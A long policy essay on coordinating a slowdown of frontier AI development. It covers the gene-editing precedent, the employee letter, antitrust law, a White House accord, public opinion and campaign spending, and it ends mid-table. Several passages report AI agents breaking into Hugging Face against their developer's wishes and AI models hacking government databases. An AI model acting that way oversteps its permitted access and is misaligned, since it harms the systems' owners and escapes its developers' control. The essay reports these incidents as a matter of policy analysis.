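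Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position give weight to what the others think and, in some cases, act only if most of the group would. The drawback is that a majority can wrongly reject a good idea. Their model fits a single irreversible step, such as releasing a powerful open-weight model, better than it fits a long race that several companies have already joined.

### A gene-editing experiment that most scientists opposed

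In November 2018 a Chinese biophysicist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors already had a simpler way to keep the virus from reaching a child. The editing tool, CRISPR, was cheap and widely available, so many laboratories could have tried the same thing.

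The profession had a norm against using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit had declared it irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. Chinese health ministry guidelines also forbade it, but carried no criminal penalty.

The evidence of ambition in this case is unusually direct. MIT Technology Review obtained an ethics statement in which the team said it hoped to be "a stand-out" in a competitive global field and predicted that its work would surpass in vitro fertilisation, which had won a Nobel Prize. He Jiankui said he felt a responsibility to set an example as well as to be first. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and said that he and two collaborators had sought fame and profit. The Chinese authorities had an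 interest in blaming a few individuals, so the team's own statement is better evidence than the court's finding.

Several American scientists knew about He Jiankui's plans before the announcement, but none of them raised the alarm publicly. Matthew Porteus of Stanford told him that he disapproved. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, wrote that he would rather not be kept informed.

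Afterwards, colleagues condemned the work, no leading journal published it, and his university dismissed him. Being first earned him no scientific credit. This response may discourage others who want the same kind of recognition, but it came too late to protect the twins.

### Which of these motives money, law and colleagues can reach

Outsiders can change the reward for being first more easily than a person's character. If every developer had to wait the same length of time, the leader would usually stay ahead, and researchers would lose little credit by being careful. Funders can attach conditions to grants. Journals can reduce the penalty for coming second, as *PLOS Biology* did in 2018 when it began to consider papers submitted within six months of a rival's publication as if the rival's had not appeared. These measures have little influence on a company that pays for its own research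 and announces the results on its own website, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes.

Frontier AI research, unlike gene editing, requires computing power that few people can afford. A rule about large amounts of compute would therefore reach people driven by curiosity along with everyone else, at least until the same work became cheap. Without such a bottleneck, curiosity looks harder to regulate, because people don't need to be paid to be curious.

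The law cannot make founders trust their rivals, but it can give them less reason for distrust. If inspectors could see inside every frontier laboratory, a founder would have less reason to think that only his own company was careful, which would weaken the argument "better us than them". Inspection wouldn't satisfy someone who simply wants to be the person who builds frontier AI. The law can only counter that motive by punishing the act itself, as China did in 2021 when it made implanting gene-edited human embryos a crime.

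Colleagues can often act sooner than funders or governments because they tend to know about a project first. They can refuse to join it, withhold their admiration or warn others. Mathematicians have tried to use this influence in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed and more than 4,400 people have signed. It asks mathematicians to consider whether protecting their values is worth delaying results, and to withdraw from harmful work if necessary. It also criticises companies that publicise results "on market timelines" before other mathematicians can evaluate them.

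The declaration appeared three months before the Navier–Stokes dispute and did not prevent it. It concedes that mathematicians have no role in corporate decisions comparable to the one they have in universities and public policy. The company employees who know most about a risky project often own shares and want it to succeed. The declaration asks companies to let these employees speak openly about corporate policies, but it has no way to enforce this.

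## Why companies ask for a common rule instead of slowing down alone

A company that slows down alone is the only one to lose ground, and it can delay dangerous AI by no more than its lead over the next company. Suppose company A would build a dangerously capable model in January and company B would build one in March. If A alone waits three months, B's model comes first, in March, so the first such model is delayed by only two months and A loses its lead. If B alone waits, even for a year, the first model still arrives in January. If a rule makes both wait three months, the first model arrives in April and A is still two months ahead. The problem is therefore more than a prisoner's dilemma, because a company willing to lose ground by slowing down alone may still achieve little.

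*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A leading company that slows down alone can therefore give the world some extra weeks or months, but probably not a year. It may give a little more if its rivals copy its work, because its delay then slows them too.

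### What employees asked for in July

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

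The signatories wanted companies to be able to slow down later, with a third party holding them all to the same rules, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Notebookcheck counted 1,293 two days later, and the software developer Simon Willison reported 1,324 in early August. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved on the first day has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About a quarter of signatories were anonymous.

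Many of the other signatories were senior, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines, and Google's head of AI safety. Most of their colleagues did not sign, at least at first. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes a first-evening estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. He also noticed that Musk's company was missing.

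Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. OpenAI's endorsement was conditional, saying that AI development might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it. Meta was divided. Its chief AI scientist signed the letter on the same day that Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

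Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, raised the most awkward objection: "It is their company. They could just stop." Other critics made the familiar charge of regulatory capture. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed, replied that every signatory he knew was sincere. That may be true, but people can be sincere and still be in a position to stop.

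In July the signatories could answer that they had not said it was time to slow down. That answer no longer works, because several of their employers' leaders said in September that it was. The signatories still have a weaker answer, that stopping alone would gain little time. This is a good reply to someone who wants one company to stop for a year, but it doesn't excuse the leading company from a delay of a few weeks, which its lead would cover, or any company from preparing. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

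Some people thought the letter was too timid. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, wanted the signatories to ask for the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with him on the substance but thought many of the signatories would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop".

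### Amodei's three steps and his rivals' replies

By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to begin pacing AI development, not just have the option to do so. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to show the faults that researchers needed to study. Current models do show them, so he believes even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

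His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders lasting access similar to its employees'. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
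3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and wrote that they had started work by November. A company that promised to slow down could use such evaluators to prove that it had, though their presence alone doesn't slow development.

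His rivals' replies varied in substance. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He also called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) reports that Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right", which committed his company to nothing. Hassabis also backed a slower pace that day. In July he had proposed his own plan, a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), this body would test models before release, voluntarily at first, and its reviews could later become binding. The clearest promise made that Saturday was therefore to have embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI could both do without slowing down.

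### Why an agreement to slow down could be illegal

A company can admit evaluators or delay a model on its own, but agreeing with its rivals to delay may break antitrust law. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those that fix prices or limit output, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by their effect on competition. If three AI companies agreed to release one new model a year instead of two, customers would wait longer for better products, and each company would save the cost of keeping up with the others. A court could treat that agreement as a cartel limiting output. The companies would risk fines of $100 million or more, their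 executives would risk up to ten years in prison, and customers could sue for three times their losses.

Companies that agree to slow down may not be able to defend the agreement under antitrust law by arguing that it protects safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly designed structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and said that anyone who thought competition was bad for a particular industry should take the matter to Congress. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. Such a delay would have harmed the public, whereas an AI slowdown might protect it, but both would involve competitors agreeing to delay a technology.

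Competitors may, however, jointly lobby the government for a law that restricts them all. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that such lobbying doesn't violate the Sherman Act, even if the companies hope the law will hurt their competitors. Companies thus have a legal as well as a commercial reason to ask the government to set the pace of AI development instead of agreeing on it among themselves.

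The government could remove the legal risk most simply by setting the pace itself, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other. Congress could also exempt a narrow class of agreements from antitrust law. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and give the participants a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let suppliers coordinate scarce medical equipment during the pandemic. It is much less clear whether the power could cover an agreement to build less of something, because Congress designed the act to increase supply.

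The Justice Department can issue a business review letter telling companies whether it intends to challenge a plan, but this would offer less protection because customers could still sue. Informal encouragement from officials offers no protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court restored the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, although the companies said that officials had known and approved.

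*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to organise safety talks until Washington provides leadership. Companies could abuse an exemption, because those that tell each other when their next models are due can also work out when they needn't cut prices. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring officials to attend the talks, publishing what the companies agree and giving the exemption an end date.

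Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He was right about everything a company can do by itself, including better security and more testing, but companies need the government for a joint limit on speed.

### The White House accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump now prefers for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for his AI company and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies with frontier models should have:

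1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and to make sure that the company acts on them.

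These layers address real weaknesses. OpenAI employees who worried about security before the July break-in took their concerns to executives who also wanted to release the models on time. A board committee that could hear directly from the security staff might have heard the same concerns from people under less pressure to meet the schedule.

The one-page accord creates no legal duties and has no deadline, no penalties and no one to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

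Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". There is some support for this view, since even Zuckerberg and Musk signed a document that included outside evaluation and board oversight, and future legislators could build on it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

Others thought it was enough. Basu reported that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and that Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Karpf had objected to self-policing two weeks earlier. He thinks that new technologies develop in whatever direction makes money unless regulation changes what is profitable, and that a few unregulated companies racing for customers and investors will produce the worst results.

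The accord could become a first step toward legal oversight or a substitute for it, depending on what Congress and the White House do next. It does very little to slow AI development. A company could put all four layers in place and still train its next model as fast as before, so each signatory has the same reason to hurry as it had before signing. The regular meetings don't solve this, because the accord is not a law and provides no antitrust exemption. Executives who used the meetings to agree on a slower pace would be taking the legal risk themselves.

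### What companies have actually slowed

Anthropic has made the clearest voluntary delays. It adopted the 14-day wait and postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei attributed the decision to a wish for higher standards, not to any particular incident. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft.

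| | Length | What it delays | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps with the next | 14 days | Use of a finished model in research | Each new frontier model |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 6 weeks | The start of one training run | Once |
| Amodei's proposal for the law | 60 to 90 days | Use of a much stronger model in research | Each such model |

Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait could add up to about eight weeks for this generation of models, close to the shorter wait that Amodei wants the law to impose. Only the 14-day wait will happen again. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading companies are so close together. That fairly describes what Anthropic gave up, but the benefit to everyone else is harder to judge. The delay may have postponed a new level of danger by up to six weeks if Anthropic's next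 model would have been the most capable in the world, or by no time at all if a rival was about to release something equally capable.

OpenAI's clearest slowdown followed an accident, the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI shut down the unreleased model involved, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. It also said that none of the models it planned to release soon had taken part in the attack, so these measures may not have delayed any product.

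The break-in also tested an earlier pledge by OpenAI. Its safety policy says the company will pause development until it has better controls if danger reaches a "critical" level. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed it. A company that decides for itself whether it has reached such a level can continue development without formally breaking its pledge.

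### What an outsider can check

The public can see when a company releases a model, but not when it starts training one. Under StanislavKrym's post about the pretraining delay, a reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and be ready to spend the next few weeks refining the results anyway. Another reader replied that faking such a public claim would be dangerous because an employee could expose it. That is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on an employee knowing the facts and being willing to risk a valuable job.

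Embedded evaluators could do better, because access to the records of Anthropic's computers would let them confirm that no large pretraining run began before January. To find out whether this was a delay, they would also need to see the schedule from before the decision and check how the company used the free time and computing power. If its researchers spent the six weeks on experiments that made the next model quicker to train, Anthropic could make up part of the delay later.

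The 14-day wait looks easier to check because it has a clear beginning and end, but it is hard to decide what counts as helping to improve the next model. If an engineer asks the new model to fix a fault in a program, and that program later prepares training data, the model has arguably helped. Evaluators would need a definition strict enough to cover such cases and records detailed enough to find them.

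Rivals have more at stake in these answers than the public does, because they have to decide whether they can risk matching the delay. They can't inspect Anthropic's computers, and Anthropic would not want them to, so they have to rely on what its evaluators are free to publish.

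## How political will forms and what defeats it

A common limit on speed needs a government willing to impose it. When governments do nothing, people usually blame a lack of political will, and often they mean only that nothing has happened. Post, Raile and Raile (2010), in *Defining Political Will*, gave the phrase a meaning that people can check. In their definition, political will exists when four conditions hold at once:

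1. Enough decision-makers support a policy to pass it and carry it out, despite anyone with the power to block it.
2. They share an understanding of the problem and have put it on the government's formal agenda.
3. They are committed to supporting the policy, even when that costs them something.
4. They agree on a solution that could work.

Each missing condition calls for a different remedy. For example, better evidence may help legislators agree on what the problem is, but it won't give them the votes to override a president. *Understanding change as politics not political will*, a paper on the British government's website, argues that "lack of will" often hides a collective action problem, in which people fail to act together even though they would all benefit. That describes the AI companies fairly well, but it fits Congress less well because Congress can bind every American company with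 one law.

### The four conditions in December 2026

The United States doesn't yet have enough decision-makers who support slowing frontier AI. A federal law normally needs a majority in the House of Representatives, 60 of 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Hashim (2026) estimated in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the morning after the vote, that they might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 of 435 House seats. They would then need only four Republican senators to end debate, but 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto by President Trump, so his position matters more than anyone else's.

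In September Trump called the campaign against AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). When reporters asked him two weeks later why AI executives should regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Hashim thinks the election defeat could lead Trump to sign a bill he would have refused a year ago, but this is a guess, and Hashim admits that nothing is certain with Trump.

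AI is on Congress's formal agenda, but legislators disagree about which problem to solve. Speaking about unsafe models, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the Senate that every colleague he had talked to thought Congress needed to act, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, says he shares the concern about safety but also wants to deal with conflicting state laws and to win a race with China.

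Commitment is hard to observe, so Post and colleagues suggest checking whether politicians have said things in public that would be embarrassing to take back. Some Democrats mentioned AI in their victory speeches, and a few Republicans have taken clear positions. Senator Josh Hawley wants mandatory testing before release, and Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a "kill switch" for models that go rogue. None of them has yet had to vote for a rule that would reduce jobs or investment in their own state.

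Agreement on a solution is the weakest of the four. By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Democrats had competing plans before the election, and *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) argues that they won it with little consensus about AI. A large majority may make agreement harder, because when a party doesn't need every vote, its members can hold out for their own versions.

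### What the public thinks and how much it cares

In a survey of 2,140 American adults, 64% said AI is developing too fast, about a quarter said the speed is about right and 8% said it is too slow (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Some 76% of Democrats said it is too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. The survey ran from 24 to 28 September and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

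These answers show worry more clearly than support for any particular law, since someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a pause. When the survey asked how important various aims should be to the government, about 80% of respondents said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). That is awkward for politicians who cite China as the reason not to regulate. But respondents could call every aim important, so the answers do not show which one they would give up.

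When pollsters ask voters to choose a single issue, almost none choose AI. The table combines the AP-NORC results with polls cited in Hashim and his co-authors' September article and in *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | How fast AI is developing in the United States | 64% too fast |
| AP-NORC, September | How important it is for the government to keep AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |
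| Politico, September | How great the risk is that AI "will destroy humanity" | 63% at least moderate |
| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue in deciding their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5% AI or data centres |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | "The most important problem facing the US today" | 3% AI |

A politician can safely ignore an opinion that 64% of people hold if none of them will base their vote on it. For this reason, Raile, Raile and colleagues (2014) warn in *Defining Public Will* against treating majority opinion as public will, which also requires people to agree on a remedy and keep up the pressure. Their case study is gun control.

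A small group of voters can decide a close election if they care enough about an issue to switch sides. In a race that would otherwise end 51% to 49%, the result reverses if just over 1% of voters switch. Brad Carson, who leads the pro-safety campaign network Public First, says that politics is about assembling such groups. Campaign managers seem to have thought that AI could move some votes. The Democrats' campaign committee suggested messages about AI and data centres in nearly half of the key House races, and technology ranked sixth among the subjects of Democratic advertising.

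Voters who want action also have no obvious party to reward. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. It also found that 67% disapproved of how Trump handles the issue.

### What the July break-in changed

Public worry can last for years without producing a law. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain the timing by describing three largely independent streams: problems that people notice, solutions that specialists have been working on, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A "policy window" opens when the streams come together, and it usually closes soon. A focusing event, such as a disaster, can open the window by drawing wide attention to a problem.

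The July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, had many features of a focusing event. It was sudden, had an identifiable cause, and suggested that something worse could happen. Until then, politicians could dismiss an AI system acting against its developer's wishes as science fiction. Other companies soon disclosed incidents of their own, and by late September Roll Call was describing reports of AI models hacking into government databases as increasingly common. A September poll cannot show how much of the public's worry came from these incidents, but the incidents gave politicians something concrete to talk about.

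Washington responded with a lot of activity, but by early December Congress had still passed no law to slow or license frontier AI. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the autumn recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Hawley and a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The White House brought the companies together to sign its voluntary accord. In October it set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting, the group commissioned a report on AI risks and asked one member to set up a way to report incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety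 PACs gain ground*.

Post and colleagues warn that governments sometimes study an issue "to death", which looks like action but prevents it. The Super Intelligence Force could end up doing the same. Incident reporting would be a real improvement if companies had to take part and somebody had the staff to read the reports.

In Kingdon's terms, the policy window opened before a solution was ready. Cruz had been negotiating a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but the talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said the committee could not now take up a bill before the "lame duck" session, the weeks between an election and the new Congress. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said the Senate should come back before the election if AI caused a catastrophe, and otherwise take up the issue afterwards.

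Schatz's plan was practical, but it shows the danger of relying on focusing events. The July break-in did little damage and led to little legislation. A disaster large enough to force Congress to act quickly might be the harm the law should have prevented. Repeated smaller incidents can keep an issue alive, though people may also get used to them. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a common cycle in which the public becomes alarmed, realises what a solution would require, and then loses interest.

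### Concentrated gains and scattered harms

Mancur Olson, another economist, explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group often gets its way against a much larger one. A hypothetical safety rule might save each of 340 million Americans $40 a year in expected harm, or $13.6 billion in total, and cost each of five AI companies $2 billion, or $10 billion in total. The country would be $3.6 billion better off with the rule. But few people would spend a week campaigning to save $40, especially when they would get the same benefit by staying home. Each company has $2 billion at stake, and the five can easily meet to plan a response.

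The political scientist James Q. Wilson used the same idea in 1980 to sort policies by who gains and who loses. Policies that benefit many people but impose large losses on a few are the hardest to pass. He thought they usually need a skilled campaigner to speak for people who are not organised, and that a scandal or crisis helps.

Frontier AI differs from this picture in that some people inside the industry want regulation and have money to spend on it. OpenAI and Anthropic employees have donated to political groups that favour safety rules, so the side representing the scattered public is richer than Olson would have predicted. But these donors may not share the views or priorities of, for example, a truck driver worried about his job.

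Companies also influence legislators without giving them money. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help politicians who already agree with them, by supplying research, draft text and advice on tactics. This help is especially valuable in AI, because the companies know things about their unreleased models that no congressional office can find out alone. A legislator who wants to write a workable rule has to ask the companies it would govern, and those companies don't all want the same rules. Gold and Wu reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate Commerce talks in September.

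Investors can put pressure on a government without lobbying. In *The Market as Prison* (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that businesses respond to unwelcome policies by investing less, because they expect lower returns. Jobs and tax revenue fall, voters blame the government, and politicians learn to avoid such policies. Irwin and colleagues reported a similar reaction within days of the midterms, when technology shares dropped because investors feared that Democrats would slow data centre construction. Since AI shares make up so much of Americans' savings, slowing AI could at first make many of the people it protects poorer, a problem that grows as the country invests more in AI.

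### How a single senator stopped a bill

On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would give a new federal board access to frontier models at least 45 days before release. He asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a formal vote if nobody objects. Cruz objected, and the bill went no further that day.

Cruz said the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of different state laws, and he described AI development as a race with China. He also said Congress must not legislate on AI hastily. Negotiators could meet most of these objections by changing the bill. His objection about China is harder to meet, because any effective rule would slow American companies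 to some degree.

The failed request is little evidence of how many senators supported the bill, because it would have failed even with 99 in favour. Cruz blocked members of both parties. A day later he stopped a bill by a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn, that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

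A bill that takes the ordinary route still faces many people who can stop it, whom political scientists call veto players. If a bill needs the consent of k veto players, and each agrees with probability q independently of the others, its chance of passing is qᵏ. A bill that must get past a House committee, the full House, a Senate committee, 60 senators and the president, with an 80% chance at each, has only a 33% chance of becoming law. Real veto players are not independent, and an election can change several of them at once, as it did in November. But one unwilling veto player can be enough to stop a law against a dangerous model, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, where one willing company is enough to build the model.

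Congress has sometimes worked around its own veto points. In the late 1980s it wanted to close surplus military bases, but every base had a local representative who fought to save it. Post and colleagues describe how Congress set up a bipartisan commission to draw up one list. The president had to accept or reject all of it, and Congress could stop the closures only by rejecting the whole list. A commission could put together a package of AI rules in the same way. But the base commission worked because Congress already agreed that there were too many bases, and legislators have not yet reached a similar agreement on the pace of AI.

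### Campaign money in the midterms

Much of the industry's campaign money went through super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates. The best known was Leading the Future, which opposed most AI regulation. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Public First, which Anthropic backs, supported candidates who favoured safety rules.

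The two networks together spent $50.7 million in the party primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores had written an AI regulation bill as a New York state legislator. Leading the Future succeeded in defeating him in the Democratic primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

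By October, Leading the Future's donors had lost enthusiasm. The network reported no new donations in the third quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after protests by OpenAI's staff, and Conway was said to regret giving any money. Hashim and Irwin reported that the network had spent $28.4 million by mid-October, out of the more than $100 million it began with. Meanwhile, newer safety groups were spending more. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million, and Public First gave another $3 million to support Scott Wiener, a Californian who has long worked on AI safety laws.

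Leading the Future lost its biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called it "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $250 million from the cryptocurrency and AI industries together. Their side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. Because her total combines the two industries, it is weak evidence about AI alone.

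These results do not prove that AI money backfired. Democrats did better than almost anyone had predicted, and many of the losing Republicans would have lost even if the AI industry had not backed them. Safety groups that backed Democrats benefited from the same swing. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' success partly to anxiety about AI, but Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests, and the polls on voters' main concerns support him.

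The money may have had a larger effect on politicians who were not in a close race, because a super PAC does not have to defeat many people if the others fear being next. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry less after November, which would remove one obstacle to a law. But Leading the Future still had at least $20 million in October, and wealthy donors can return before 2028.

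### Why data centres stirred voters more than models did

Voters acted much more decisively on data centres. On 3 November, they voted to limit them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, 2026). Five places adopted full bans and twelve adopted partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra reviews of developments that included data centres.

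Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, as Trapnell (2026) reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. In a poll by Bowling Green State University in October, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat there after calling his opponent "the face of data centers".

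Olson's argument helps explain the difference. Complaints about data centres are mainly about electricity bills, water, noise and land. People living near a planned site know they would be affected, they can meet in a town hall, and each has more than $40 at stake. Voters in these places could also decide the matter themselves, without needing the approval of 60 senators or the president.

Local bans on data centres are a crude way to slow frontier AI. A developer can build in the next county or another state, and a limit on megawatts restricts storing hospital records as much as a dangerous training run. Enough bans could still make compute scarcer. Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States. Legislators who want to regulate models could build on the public anger behind the bans, but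 they might instead satisfy it with cheaper electricity and leave the models unregulated.

### Regulatory capture and who pays for a rule

Even a Congress that wants to act must decide whether to trust proposals from the companies it would regulate. David Sacks's charge against Amodei has a serious precedent in economics. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals of 30 November also met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Supporters of such rules reply that a company can profit from a law that the public also needs, and that the risks would be real even if Anthropic did not exist.

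It is more useful to ask whom a particular rule would burden than to argue about motives, which won't settle the matter because nearly everyone involved has an interest. Irwin and colleagues reported, for example, that executives at Sacks's venture capital firm are among the directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group.

Suppose a law made every AI developer pay $50 million a year for audits. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with annual sales of $100 million would spend half. The law would protect large companies, whatever lawmakers intended. If it applied only to developers that spend billions on training, the start-up would pay nothing and the charge of regulatory capture would be much weaker.

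Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days does fairly well on this test because it would mainly burden the leading companies, including Anthropic. But if every company waits equally long, the leader stays ahead, and Anthropic already follows some of its own proposals, so complying with them would burden it less than its rivals. Congress could learn more by offering Anthropic a version that hurts it, such as a longer wait for whichever company is ahead, and seeing whether Anthropic still supports it.

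The same test applies when there is no rule. Leading the Future wanted Congress to override state AI laws without replacing them with an equivalent federal standard. Developers would have saved the cost of complying, and people who might be hurt in an accident would have carried more of the risk.

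## What governments can do by law

Governments can use the law to change what a developer gains by hurrying. Liability makes a company pay for more of the harm it causes. Mandatory testing, with a power to block models that fail, delays the reward for building a model until it passes. Conditions on public funding apply to researchers who depend on it. Governments can also limit the research directly, by capping how much computing power a company may put into it or by requiring a waiting period before a new model may help with it.

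| Tool | Trigger | Who decides | Penalty | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Someone suffers harm | Courts | Damages | Having too little money to pay |
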